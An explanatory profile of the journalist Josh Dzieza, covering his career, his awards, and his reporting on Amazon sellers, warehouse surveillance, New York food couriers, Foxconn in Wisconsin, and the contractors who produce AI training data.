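# Josh Dzieza: his career in journalism and his reporting on technology, labor and AI

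## How did Josh Dzieza become an investigations editor?

Josh Dzieza is a feature writer and investigations editor at The Verge, an American technology news site. He writes long reported articles on technology, science and business, many of them about the people whose work keeps a product running. Readers of AI coverage know him best for "AI Is a Lot of Work", a June 2023 feature on the workers who prepare training data for AI systems, and for a March 2026 feature on laid-off lawyers and scientists who now do similar work. According to his staff profile at The Verge, he has also reported on Amazon's marketplace, couriers for food delivery apps, and electronics manufacturer Foxconn's failed factory in Wisconsin.

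Much of this reporting concerns platform work, which is paid tasks that a company hands out through an app or website, usually without guaranteed hours. Platform workers are often independent contractors, whom the law treats as self-employed, so they lack most of an employee's protections, such as overtime pay. In data annotation, people sort, label, write or grade material so that developers can train an AI system on it. One annotator's job is to categorize credit-card transactions by type of purchase, according to a passage of the 2023 feature reproduced in Pixel Envy's blog post *Inside the A.I. Factory*.

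Dzieza wrote about couriers before he wrote about annotators, and he treats the two as one subject. In an extract from the 2026 feature that the blog Almost Social highlighted in *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026), a worker worries less about AI itself than about insecure platform work spreading to office professions after changing taxi driving and food delivery.

### From the Daily Beast to The Verge

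Dzieza started out as something of a generalist. According to *Josh Dzieza*, the short biography he wrote as a contributor to MIT Technology Review, he was first a reporter at the Daily Beast, where he covered cities, energy and, occasionally, surfing. He then became an editor at Newsweek, and after that a freelancer who wrote about technology and the environment. He published three pieces with MIT Technology Review and others with Surface magazine and the Paris Review. The biography doesn't date any of this work, and the first firm date in his career is 2014, when he joined The Verge.

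No public source gives the date of his promotion to investigations editor. His byline carried the title by June 2023, and his profile at The Verge has kept it through several updates without giving a starting year. *Josh Dzieza*, an undated biography on Wisconsin Public Radio's site, describes him as "a writer and editor" at The Verge who covers science, climate and technology. It includes an honor from 2017 but not the much bigger prize he won in 2022, so someone at the station probably wrote it between those years. If the description was accurate, he was already editing at The Verge before he had the investigations title. But radio stations often shorten guests' titles, so the biography is weak evidence of when he was promoted.

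Dzieza kept reporting after he took the new title. He wrote the 2023 and 2026 features, and a colleague, Kevin Nguyen, edited the 2023 one. It is hard to tell from outside how much of his job is editing other people's investigations, because a staff profile lists a writer's bylines but not the stories he edited.

### Bees and sand

Dzieza won his first major prize for "Bees, Inc.", a story about bees in the January/February 2015 issue of the magazine Pacific Standard. He had joined The Verge by then, but he may well have begun the story as a freelancer, since it required travel and print magazines work months ahead.

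The article is about commercial pollination, in which beekeepers truck their hives from crop to crop and charge growers for pollinating them. Journalists had already written a great deal about colony collapse, in which most of a hive's worker bees vanish, but Dzieza looked at the business that has to absorb the losses. The National Association of Science Writers wrote in *2016 Science in Society Journalism Award winners* (2016) that the article follows how beekeepers manage their colonies through economic trouble, habitat destruction, colony collapse and infestations of parasitic Varroa mites. The prize judges wrote that it "flips assumptions" about a widely covered problem. They took its conclusion to be that people have done so much damage that they must now be the custodians of the honeybee, which on that view is a kind of livestock.

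Commercial beekeepers are constantly on the move, so Dzieza had to follow them into the field, Shaffer recounts in *Awards night*, a report on the prize-giving. Shaffer credits the story's new angle to Dzieza's attention to the history and inner workings of the beekeeping industry.

The sand feature, which he wrote after joining The Verge, is about another natural thing that now has a price. As rising seas erode beaches, coastal towns buy sand to rebuild them, and the market for suitable sand grows. According to WPR, the piece was a notable story in the 2017 volume of *The Best American Science and Nature Writing*. This is a modest distinction, since the annual anthology reprints a selection of articles and lists others as notable.

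In both features, Dzieza treats something most readers would consider part of nature as a supply chain, with suppliers, customers and shortages. He later did much the same with the internet. He wrote, for instance, about the difficult work of repairing undersea data cables and about how Wikipedia survives while other parts of the web decay. His reporting on AI is similar, since it begins with the question of where training data comes from and who makes it.

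### Features shared with New York Magazine

The Verge and New York Magazine jointly published Dzieza's best-known labor stories: "Revolt of the Delivery Workers", his September 2021 feature on food couriers; "AI Is a Lot of Work", in June 2023; and his 2026 feature on professionals who train AI. The first two were cover stories.

In practice, one reporter writes each article, and both titles run it and share the credit. A 2023 feature's magazine prize entry, which appears in the American Society of Magazine Editors' *Feature Writing*, lists both editors in chief, Nilay Patel of The Verge and David Haskell of New York, but the only story editor it lists is Nguyen, of The Verge. So The Verge seems to have done the hands-on editing, at least for that article. Pixel Envy, however, linked to New York's website and described the feature as written for New York in collaboration with The Verge.

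The arrangement can also make one article look like several, because the same piece appears under different headlines. "AI Is a Lot of Work" and "Inside the AI Factory" are the same 2023 feature. The 2026 feature is called "You Could Be Next" in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, a post that credits both publications. Dzieza's profile at The Verge lists it as "The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers", and Almost Social has a third version with scientists in place of the PhDs.

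Sharing was simple while Vox Media, a digital publisher, owned both titles, as it did in 2023. AdExchanger reported in *What Remains of Vox Media Is Getting Bought by Penske Media Corp* that Penske Media Corporation, the owner of Variety and Rolling Stone, invested $100 million in Vox Media that year and became its largest shareholder, with 20%.

Vox Media broke up in 2026, and New York Magazine and The Verge went to different buyers. In May, James Murdoch's holding company, Lupa Systems, announced that it would buy New York Magazine, the website Vox and Vox Media's podcast network. The price was more than $300 million for roughly half of Vox Media, and the Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal in early July, according to *James Murdoch's $300 Million Vox and New York Magazine Deal* (Manfredi, 2026). Lupa Systems announced within days that it had completed the purchase. Penske Media Corporation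 had agreed in June to buy The Verge, Eater, SB Nation and several other brands, and to put them in a new subsidiary called PMX.

Murdoch's half kept the name Vox Media, so The Verge is no longer part of Vox Media. All three of Dzieza's shared features date from before the split. Neither buyer addressed joint publishing when it announced its deal, and a fourth shared feature would now require an agreement between two separate companies.

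### Prizes and finalist places

Dzieza's work has won three prizes and reached the final round for three more.

| Year | Award | Category | Story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Science in Society Journalism Award | Longform | "Bees, Inc." | Won |
| 2022 | Loeb Award | Feature | "Revolt of the Delivery Workers" | Won |
| 2022 | James Beard Award | Investigative reporting | "Revolt of the Delivery Workers" | Finalist |
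| 2024 | National Magazine Award | Feature writing | "AI Is a Lot of Work" | Finalist |
| 2024 | Online Journalism Award | Technology reporting, medium newsroom | "AI Is a Lot of Work" | Finalist |
| 2026 | Online Journalism Award | AI reporting, medium newsroom | "The Invisible Labor of AI" | Won (tie) |

The award for the bee story came with $2,500. Fellow science journalists and editors judge the entries. The National Association of Science Writers set up the award without subsidy from any professional or commercial interest, so that it could go to critical work that an interest group would not reward.

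Dzieza won a Loeb Award, one of the main American prizes for business journalism, for "Revolt of the Delivery Workers". The business school of the University of California, Los Angeles runs the awards. Dzieza's profile at The Verge mentions the award but not the story. The Gerald Loeb Awards' *Lifetime Achievement Award presented to Michelle Singletary of The Washington Post* (2022) names the story in its winners' list and credits both New York Magazine and The Verge. The trade site Talking Biz News gives the category.

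*Here are the 2022 Media Award Nominees* (2022), from the James Beard Foundation, lists Dzieza as one of three investigative nominees for the same article. The awards are for writing and broadcasting about food and drink. Another of the nominations went to Claudia Irizarry Aponte and Josefa Velasquez of THE CITY, a local news site, for a series on New York's delivery workers and the protections they won. Dzieza was therefore one of several reporters covering a story that local journalists were following closely.

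Dzieza was one of five finalists for feature writing at the American Society of Magazine Editors' National Magazine Awards for "AI Is a Lot of Work". Jay Kirk won that year for an article in The New York Times Magazine. Dzieza's feature was also a finalist at the Online Journalism Awards, in technology reporting for medium-sized newsrooms, according to the Online News Association's *AI Is a Lot of Work*.

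"The Invisible Labor of AI" is the title of an award entry made up of two Verge stories about Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and the people who produce it. Dzieza reported one of them with his colleague Hayden Field. The Online News Association's *The invisible labor of AI* does not give the headlines, but the stories are almost certainly the 2026 feature and "Who's making the most money in AI? It's not who you think", which carries both reporters' names. The category was open to work from April 3, 2025 to March 30, 2026, according to Aspen Digital (2026), the association's partner for the prize, and the 2026 feature falls just inside that period.

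In September 2026, McGregor announced the entry as a winner for medium-sized newsrooms in *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (2026). It tied with a Hearst Connecticut Media Group project on teenagers and their chatbot "boyfriends". The entry's own page is out of date and still lists it as a "finalist". The winners' list credits The Verge and no individual reporter, so Field shares this prize too.

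## How did he report on platforms and the people who depend on them?

Before the courier story that won him a Loeb Award, Dzieza wrote about the outside companies that sell goods on Amazon Marketplace. The Verge published that feature, "Prime and Punishment", in December 2018. Marketplace had about 6 million sellers, and their sales that year were almost double Amazon's own retail sales, according to Dzieza (2019), in *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace*, a blog's repost of the feature. He wanted to know what happens when one company runs a market so large that it has to act as lawmaker, police and judge.

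### How to get a rival suspended

Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes, woke one August morning to find 16 new five-star reviews of a scope that normally got one a day. Many described a different scope. He reported the reviews to Amazon, and most disappeared within days. Two weeks later Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, froze the money in his account and took down his listings.

A competitor had framed him. Amazon punishes fake reviews severely, so a seller can try to get a rival suspended by buying them for the rival's product. Obvious fakes work best, such as reviews in broken English or praise for an unrelated item. Amazon's software flags the victim, a worker sends the suspension notice, and the saboteur moves up a place in the search results. A higher place is valuable because about 70% of searches on Amazon are for generic products, and customers often buy the first thing they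 see.

Plansky then had to appeal. Amazon requires a "plan of action" in which the seller admits a fault and explains how he will correct it, which is difficult for an innocent seller. Plansky and his consultant, Cynthia Stine, looked for something he could confess. He admitted that he had offered discounts for reviews before Amazon banned the practice, and that he had emailed customers about printable shooting targets, which software might have mistaken for bribes. Amazon rejected the appeal. It won't read the same appeal twice, so he needed a new confession, but he had nothing left to confess. He emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, and got no reply. Plansky recovered his account only after another seller gave him the name of someone senior at the company, though Stine maintains that the email to Bezos got the account restored. He put his lost sales at about $150,000.

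Plansky knew what he was accused of, but many notices give only a broad category, such as "used sold as new", when the real complaint is a peeling label on the box. One man filed appeal after appeal to prove that his Nike shoes were genuine, when the problem was that some buyers had found them too small. Amazon let him back after he promised to recommend thin socks.

Dzieza explains this by the working conditions of the people who read the appeals. Former employees told him that these people handle roughly one claim every four minutes and choose from prewritten replies. Reinstating a seller whom Amazon later suspends again counts against them, the former employees said, so rejecting an appeal is safer. This is the most useful part of the article, but it depends on sources with an interest in the matter. The former employees he names, Chris McCabe and Rachel Greer, had both become consultants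 to sellers, and Stine's firm charged $2,500 per appeal.

He also describes a fraud against a seller of survival gear, whom he calls John Harris. Harris had trademarked his watch but not the name of his Amazon store. A hijacker trademarked the store's name, using a photograph of Harris's hands as evidence, and registered it in Amazon's anti-counterfeiting program. This allowed the hijacker to remove Harris from his own listings. More than a year later, a federal court awarded Harris a $2 million default judgment, but he has little hope of collecting it.

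Amazon answered that bad actors account for a small fraction of activity on its site, that it uses machine learning and other tools to stop them, and that sellers can appeal. Dzieza had no figures to test the first claim. He interviewed about two dozen suspended sellers, enough to show how the system fails but not how often. He also reports justified suspensions, including one involving a client of Stine's who had tried to sell hand grenades. His evidence that sellers depend on Amazon is stronger, because all the suspended sellers he interviewed called the suspension process nightmarish but planned to go back to selling there as soon as possible.

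### Software that sets the pace

Amazon is also central to "How hard will the robots make us work?", which Dzieza published in The Verge in February 2020. He argued that software had already taken over much of the supervisor's job and was making everyone else's work faster and more dangerous. Politicians and technology executives were then warning that machines would soon take people's jobs. Dzieza spoke with more than 20 workers in six countries, according to the text that Basic Income Today reposted as *The robots are here, they're working in management*.

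One of them, whom Dzieza calls Jake, worked in a Florida warehouse where two or three supervisors managed more than 300 people. Jake took items off a conveyor belt and put each one in the cubby shown on a monitor. He compared the movement to doing a twisting lunge every ten seconds. Software tracked how many items he handled per hour, and a supervisor with a laptop came by when workers' numbers fell. A giant leaderboard showed the ten fastest people in real time. When Jake's back began to burn, one supervisor told him to bend his knees more when lifting. That slowed him down, so another told him to speed up. He went on disability with two damaged discs. He thought that about 75 people had started with him and that none of the others were left.

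Amazon replied that its system notifies managers, and that supervisors make all final decisions, including firings. This doesn't really answer Jake's complaint. Supervisors did talk to him, but they were enforcing a numerical target that made no allowance for a sore back.

Jake blamed his injury entirely on the pace, which his account alone can't verify. Dzieza supported the claim with an analysis by Reveal, an investigative news outlet, of documents from 23 Amazon warehouses. Almost 10% of full-time workers there had suffered serious injuries in 2018, more than twice the national average for similar work. Injuries were more common in warehouses with shelf-carrying robots. Amazon employed almost three times as many full-time warehouse staff as when it introduced the robots in 2014, but the robots had replaced walking. Workers now stood in one spot while the shelves came to them, and they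 lost the rest that walking had given them. The injury figures fit this explanation, although warehouses with robots may also differ from the others in other ways.

Dzieza did not conclude that all measurement is bad. Near the end he describes a man who left an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island for a job loading and unloading delivery trucks. The man told his new coworkers it was "like heaven". His new employer also used scanners, but only to check whether the whole team was on track for the day, and the workers decided among themselves who did what.

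Voci and Crossover, which sell monitoring software, both told Dzieza that they supply a tool and that their customers decide how to use it. Voci's software scores the emotions of call center workers, and Crossover's photographs remote workers through their webcams. Voci added that crowdsourced workers had labeled the audio used to train its program. Dzieza did not pursue this further at the time, but three years later he wrote a feature about such workers.

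### New York's app couriers

"Revolt of the Delivery Workers" appeared in September 2021 and was titled *Ride Like Hell* in the print magazine. It is about the 65,000 people who delivered food by bike in New York, most visibly for companies such as Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub. Dzieza asked what the couriers had to do to give customers a cheap service that worked.

The apps paid per delivery. Under the old arrangement, as Fortune (2024) described it, couriers logged in when they wanted and accepted or refused individual jobs, some of which might not cover the cost of gas. A city study put their average take-home pay at a little over $11 an hour, including tips, West Side Rag (2022) reported. Refusing a bad job could be risky. Relay, an app that supplied couriers to restaurants, later settled with the city and paid $200,000 to workers it had deactivated for declining long trips, according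 to Streetsblog NYC (2026).

Dzieza's main argument is that such terms get worse because apps and restaurants raise their demands after couriers find ways to make the job bearable. Older Chinese immigrants brought electric bikes into the trade in the late 2000s so that they could keep working as they aged, according to Do Lee, a Queens College professor who had written his dissertation on delivery workers. Once managers saw that e-bikes allowed more and faster deliveries, they expected that speed from everyone, so couriers in practice needed an e-bike and paid for it themselves. In Dzieza's *Revolt of the Delivery Workers*, 19-year-old Cesar Solano carries a second battery because the first lasts only seven hours and he usually works from breakfast to dinner.

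Thieves also target couriers' expensive bikes, and a courier who loses one loses several weeks' wages along with the means of earning more. The article opens at the Willis Avenue Bridge, between Manhattan and the Bronx, where thieves with guns, knives and broken bottles attacked couriers on their way home. Cesar's cousin Sergio lost two bikes in two months. He reported both thefts to the police, who made no progress, and many couriers had concluded that calling 911 was a waste of time. Streetsblog NYC's *Deliveristas March to Demand Protection on the Willis Avenue Bridge and Beyond* (2021) supports this account, reporting that about 85 delivery workers marched to a Bronx police station in June 2021, months before the feature, to demand protection on the same bridge.

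The couriers guarded the bridge themselves. Each night for nearly a month, five members of the Solano family stood under an overpass with a banner and a megaphone, holding riders back until five could cross together. The family had heard about the attacks through a Facebook page they had helped found, partly to chronicle bike thefts. Other couriers organized politically. In *Los Deliveristas Speak*, Feliz Leon interviewed leaders of the couriers' group Deliveristas Unidos shortly after a mass demonstration that April.

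New York and The Verge offered a Spanish version of the feature, so many of the couriers could read what Dzieza had written about them. Kevin Nguyen, his colleague at The Verge, wrote that John Oliver's television segment on food delivery drew heavily on the feature.

### What the city has changed since

The city's minimum pay rule comes from a law on couriers' rights that the City Council passed in 2021. Couriers had been demonstrating for months before Dzieza's article came out, and a radio report carried by WVTF (2021) credits a group of delivery workers with getting the council to act, so the article doesn't deserve credit for the law. An early gain was the right to use the bathroom in restaurants whose food they deliver.

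Minimum pay took effect in 2023. Fortune reported the following March that the apps had limited workers' hours and made it harder to tip. Lebowitz (2026) wrote in *'Really Precarious'*, an account of a new city report, that by October 2026 the minimum was $22.13 an hour and delivery companies had paid workers about $2 billion more in wages than they otherwise would have. This is a big improvement, but it doesn't mean that pay has doubled, because the old $11 was take-home pay with tips, and the new rate covers delivery time plus only some of the time a courier spends waiting. Couriers also have less freedom under the rule, because the apps now schedule shifts.

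In January 2026, Uber Eats and two smaller apps agreed to pay $5 million over violations of the pay law, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Food Delivery*. In July, Lebowitz reported in *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (2026) that large apps and middlemen were getting around the law.

Safety has improved much less. CUNY SPH's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026) bases that figure on a survey. According to the city report, couriers who fear losing their accounts hurry and take risks. One told the city that Relay had deactivated him when he wrote to say that a car had hit him. From January 2027, apps will have to give couriers notice and a reason before barring them permanently, and to offer an appeal. They will still be able to lock couriers out temporarily without explanation. Plansky's experience with Amazon suggests that a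 right of appeal is of little use unless someone at the company has the time and authority to grant the appeal.

Theft has continued too. In July 2024, Fortune reported that Sergio Solano was still waiting for other riders before crossing the Willis Avenue Bridge. By then, his family's group had more than 50,000 Facebook followers.

### Foxconn, undersea cables and Wikipedia

Dzieza's October 2020 investigation of Foxconn in Wisconsin is about a state that came to depend on a company's promises. In 2017 the Taiwanese manufacturer promised a $10 billion flat-screen factory with 20 million square feet of space and 13,000 jobs, in return for more than $4 billion in public support. By the end of 2019 the state could find only 281 eligible employees, and Foxconn needed 520 to collect its subsidy that year. The main building was about a twentieth of the planned size and almost empty, and Foxconn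 had just obtained permission to use it for storage. The company had bought no production equipment, according to *The 8th Wonder of the World*, Chan and Selden's (2020) introduction to a reprint of the article. State and local governments had meanwhile spent at least $400 million, mostly on land and infrastructure. Dzieza found that Foxconn had hired many of the employees just before a subsidy deadline and given them nothing to do, so they watched Netflix in their cubicles. It laid off many of them afterward.

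Foxconn did not answer his requests for comment before publication. Afterward it said it was disappointed that the state had denied it the subsidies, Dzieza told WNYC Studios (2020). Earlier, Foxconn had complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in The Verge's coverage after he visited in April 2019, but two weeks later it had not sent any corrections, according to The Verge. His title on the same page was reports editor, while WNYC introduced him as investigations editor, so he probably became investigations editor in 2019 or 2020.

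Two later features describe systems that work and the people who maintain them. *The Cloud Under The Sea* (2024) is about the crews who repair the roughly 800,000 miles of cable that carry data between continents. The cables break about 200 times a year, and some 20 ships stand ready to fix them. The feature opens off Japan, on a ship that starts to shake violently just as its crew is finishing a repair. Dzieza's 2025 feature on Wikipedia opens with its volunteer editors on the afternoon when Elon Musk made a gesture resembling a Nazi salute, which nobody added to the encyclopedia for some hours. His thesis is the title of a posted extract, *Wikipedia is resilient because it is boring*. Molly White, a writer and Wikipedia editor, praised his account of how the editors work and the threats they face.

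### How he builds a story

Dzieza usually looks for someone who has learned to interpret the system for everyone else. In the Amazon story this is Stine, a consultant in Dallas who guesses what suspension notices mean. She is a good choice because she doesn't share his view of Amazon. She thinks nearly everyone it suspends has done something wrong, and she hopes the company will make consultants like her an official part of the site. Do Lee has a similar role in the courier story, as a scholar who could say when e-bikes arrived and who first rode them.

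Many of his other sources are anonymous because they fear the company they describe. Harris and Jake are pseudonyms, and all 19 Foxconn employees he interviewed asked him not to name them. Readers can't check such people's stories, so he looks for documents. For Foxconn he had thousands of pages of public documents, including correspondence he got from the state through a records request. The correspondence showed the promised jobs and the subsidy growing together during negotiations. For Amazon he read court filings and saw price lists from brokers who offered stolen company data. The warehouse story has less documentation, and its best numbers come from Reveal.

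He also puts a company's denial right next to the accusation, often in parentheses. In the warehouse story, Jake says "Management was completely automated", and two sentences later Dzieza reports that Amazon disagrees.

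## What did he find out about the people who produce AI training data?

Dzieza first reported at length on data annotation in "AI Is a Lot of Work", a June 2023 feature. Over six months he interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world and tried the work himself. Most of the annotators didn't know which company ran the website that paid them until he told them.

One of these workers was a 30-year-old in Nairobi whom Dzieza calls Joe. Joe worked for an outsourcing company named CloudFactory, marking every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in footage for self-driving cars, frame by frame and from every camera angle. A clip of a few seconds took eight hours and earned him about $10. In 2019 he moved to a website called Remotasks, where he could make four times as much by running a boot camp for new annotators. Fifty recruits arrived every two weeks, and more than half usually dropped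 out. Joe admitted that the work was very boring.

### Forty-three pages on clothing

Dzieza signed up for Remotasks too. He chose a project called GFD Chunking, which turned out to mean labeling clothes in social media photos. He began with an unpaid course. The basic rule was to label real items that a real person could wear, which included dresses on mannequins but not a cartoon shoe with eyeballs.

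The test began with a picture of a magazine that contained photos of women in dresses. Dzieza assumed the dresses didn't count as clothes because nobody can wear a photograph, but they did. The next picture showed a woman taking a selfie in front of a mirror, and he learned that the reflections of her blouse and shorts also counted. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions had grown to 43 printed pages. Annotators had to label shoes but not flippers, leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor.

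Milagros Miceli, who studies data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, explained to him why this happens. A person understands "shirt" after a few examples, but a machine-learning program needs thousands, and people have to categorize them with perfect consistency. Most people would leave out a shirt in a mirror because they know it is a reflection. But the shirt and its reflection are identical pixels to the software, so it can't learn from a dataset in which annotators labeled one and skipped the other. The engineers therefore send the vendor a new rule about reflections. Then they find another odd case in the next thousand images, argue about it, and add to the guide again.

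Dzieza called the work "quite difficult" and "very strange" in an interview in WESA's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans helping to train* (2023). Remotasks soon banned his account and kept his earnings of about $1.50, presumably because he had disguised his location to see what workers in other countries saw. His brief attempt is good evidence of how confusing the instructions are, but he had to rely on others to learn what it is like to live on the work.

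### What Remotasks paid

Remotasks belongs to Scale AI, a San Francisco data vendor whose customers included OpenAI and the US military. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale said Remotasks had a different name because customers demanded confidentiality. Projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". In Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Dzieza said the tasks were also so small that workers often couldn't tell what they were for.

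Kenyan annotators told him that Remotasks had paid about $5 to $10 an hour when it first arrived. By early 2023, those he interviewed were making $1 to $3. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25. Anna Franko, a spokesperson for Scale, called its pay "fair and competitive" and said that its economists consider, among other things, what each project involves, how much expertise it calls for and how expensive it is to live in the annotator's region.

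Former Scale employees told Dzieza that pay moves much like surge pricing, depending on how many annotators are available and how quickly a customer needs the data. This explains the fall in Kenyan pay more convincingly than the cost of living, which may explain only why a Kenyan earned less than a Texan. If the employees are right, Joe's boot camps may have helped push pay down, since they trained hundreds of new annotators.

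Something similar seems to have happened in the Philippines. Tynan's newsletter, The Tynan Files, quotes a report that pay on some Remotasks projects there fell from $10 a task to less than 1 cent, around the time the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that rates gig platforms, gave Scale and Remotasks one point out of ten in 2023.

Annotators complained most often that the work was irregular. They could spend hours on instructions and unpaid training, do a dozen tasks and then see the project end. Victor, who started on Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, woke every three hours or so at night to check for new work. He once labeled elbows, knees and heads for 36 hours straight. He also held impromptu video calls to teach other annotators new tasks.

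The boot camps closed around the end of 2022, and Joe heard from colleagues that tasks were moving from Kenya to Nepal, India and the Philippines. Some annotators kept getting work by faking their location, and Victor doubled his pay by appearing to be in Malaysia. Another annotator ran several accounts and used ChatGPT to rate a different chatbot's answers, though the customer thought humans were rating them.

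### Chatbot trainers in the United States

Some of the Americans in the feature liked the job. A Texan whom Dzieza calls Anna earned about $14 an hour, plus bonuses, for talking all day with Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, and choosing the better of its two answers. She discussed science fiction and riddles with it and kept a notebook of topics for days when she ran out. She knew nothing about Remotasks, her employer, and found out who made Sparrow by asking it.

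A man Dzieza calls Lewis often made around $30 an hour on a site called Taskup.ai, where he invented scenarios to trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice. Lewis found the work "satisfying and stimulating". Taskup.ai and two similar sites appeared to belong to Surge AI, whose chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny it. Chen said that Surge paid "fair and ethical wages" and could afford to pay more than its rivals because it used fewer, better-trained people. The workers Dzieza interviewed earned $15 to $30 an hour, which supports Chen's claim, but Dzieza noted that they were a small sample of a workforce of about 100,000.

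Both journalists and AI practitioners noticed the feature. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an item in the newsletter of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that poor conditions affect the quality of annotators' work as well as their lives. David Meyer made a similar point in Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023), writing that AI developers depend on hidden workers and apparently don't get the best out of them. This gives developers a selfish reason to care about annotators' conditions. The blogger John Gruber (2023) quoted the passage on secrecy, and the campaign group Privacy International added the feature to its collection of cases in *Data labellers build AI in secret*.

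### The companies that sell the data

In December 2025, Dzieza and Hayden Field reported on the business side in *Feeding the machine*. There are no good statistics, but investors and industry insiders roughly estimated that AI developers spent over $10 billion on training data that year, with most of the money coming from about five companies (Dzieza and Field, 2025). Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, ahead of Scale's $870 million.

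Mercor grew fastest. Brendan Foody had started it in 2023 with two friends from high school, as a staffing agency that used AI to interview programmers. Early in 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Foody decided to bypass Scale and work directly with its customers. By September 2025 Mercor's revenue was running at $500 million a year, and investors soon valued it at $10 billion.

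Dzieza and Field concluded that data vendors were some of the only AI companies making a profit. Their revenue overstates their earnings, however, because much of it goes to paying workers. Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*. The boom continued in 2026. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that the job site Handshake was making almost $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training, up from an annual rate of $150 million in November 2025.

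A vendor can also collapse quickly. The Australian company Appen got 80% of its revenue from five clients, and its market value has fallen 97% since 2020. Vendors have good reason to avoid long commitments to their workers, and Dzieza's next feature is largely about how the lack of commitment affects them.

### Professionals who write rubrics

For "You Could Be Next", published in March 2026, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. Many had lost work in their own professions, sometimes to AI. Katya, a former freelance journalist, had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. Chris had drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers started using ChatGPT.

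Much of their work is writing rubrics, detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Developers use them to grade a model's answers during training. Dzieza and Field cite a rubric that OpenAI published for a question about an unresponsive neighbor. The model gets credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or longer to write. Other workers write the ideal answer, or set out the steps toward it in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

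Sometimes developers want rubrics only for requests that their model can't yet handle, so the worker first has to find a request that the model fails. This gets harder as models improve. By late 2025, a linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week was lucky to complete one, because the model kept finding the right papers even on the most obscure theory. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him.

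Mercor tracked Chris's working time to the second with a program called Insightful. It could deduct time it classed as unproductive, and it showed a prompt asking whether he was working if he didn't type for a few minutes. Each task had a target time, and Chris noticed that people who admitted to exceeding it were sometimes gone the next day. He began turning the software off while he read instructions, and if he ran over the target, he finished the task unpaid. His recorded times were therefore shorter than the time he actually worked, which may have made the targets seem reasonable to his managers.

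Vendors say they need the software to count hours and to stop workers from using AI, which would spoil the data. But time pressure can push workers to use AI. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours a task to three and a half. She switched Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write a problem that a chatbot couldn't solve.

Projects stop and start because of the way developers buy data. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry. It pays a vendor, the vendor recruits chemists, and they work until they have produced a batch of data. Everyone then waits while the developer tests how the data affects the model. If the developer comes back with different instructions, the tasks may take longer than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or demands faster work. Or the developer may decide that it needs only organic chemists, or that it needs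 biologists instead.

A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that vendors don't know what is coming either. Waiting costs them very little, though, because their workers are officially independent contractors, and a vendor can keep thousands of them on call without paying for idle time or benefits. Katya got used to leaving the dinner table when new tasks were announced on Slack, the workplace chat app. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, said she had screamed at her child while racing to get hours in before bed.

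Confidentiality agreements stop workers from telling anyone what they have worked on, so they can't use their experience to ask for more money, according to Matthew McMullen, a data industry executive. Workers on Surge's platform often learn that they have lost the job when their dashboard is suddenly empty, which they call "the dash of death".

### The Meta project

The clearest example of falling pay is a job Mercor ran for Meta. About 5,000 people watched videos from Instagram Reels and tagged what was in them, for $21 an hour. One of them was Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties who had lost 85% of her usual work over the previous year and blamed generative AI. Mercor had said the project would last through the end of 2025, but it ended the project in early November, citing "scope changes", and removed the workers from Slack.

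An email then invited them to a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. Workers who joined found it was the same job for 24% less pay, or $200 less for a 40-hour week. Mercor had deleted nearly all the chat channels, including the one for help, and workers could no longer message each other directly.

The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Paying them that rate is legal only if they really are independent contractors, because the minimum wage doesn't cover contractors.

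Others reported the pay cut before Dzieza. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that gives the same two rates and November 11 as the date workers learned of the cut, so Lindsay is not the only source for the figures. Dzieza added reporting on the deleted channels and the supervisor's message about the minimum wage.

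Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected something closer to a full-time job. This is a fair answer to complaints about irregular hours, but it doesn't explain why pay for the same work suddenly fell by $5 an hour.

### How typical are these workers?

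Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it can't show what share of all workers experienced it. He interviewed just over 30 people across the whole industry, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. By comparison, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

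Some workers did well. A playwright was making $10,000 a month, and a chemist also found work demonstrating poker and singing. Katya enjoyed her first project. Workers who joined Mercor early in its expansion said it treated them well, with better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who could answer questions.

Other journalists have found people willing to give their names. Futurism quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Katie Williams, a video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months and joked that she was training AI to take her job. Nieman Lab found journalists working for Outlier, another Scale platform, because staff jobs and freelance assignments had dried up. These accounts make Dzieza's pseudonymous ones easier to believe. Longreads recommended his 2026 feature, and Almost Social called it "unsettlingly enlightening".

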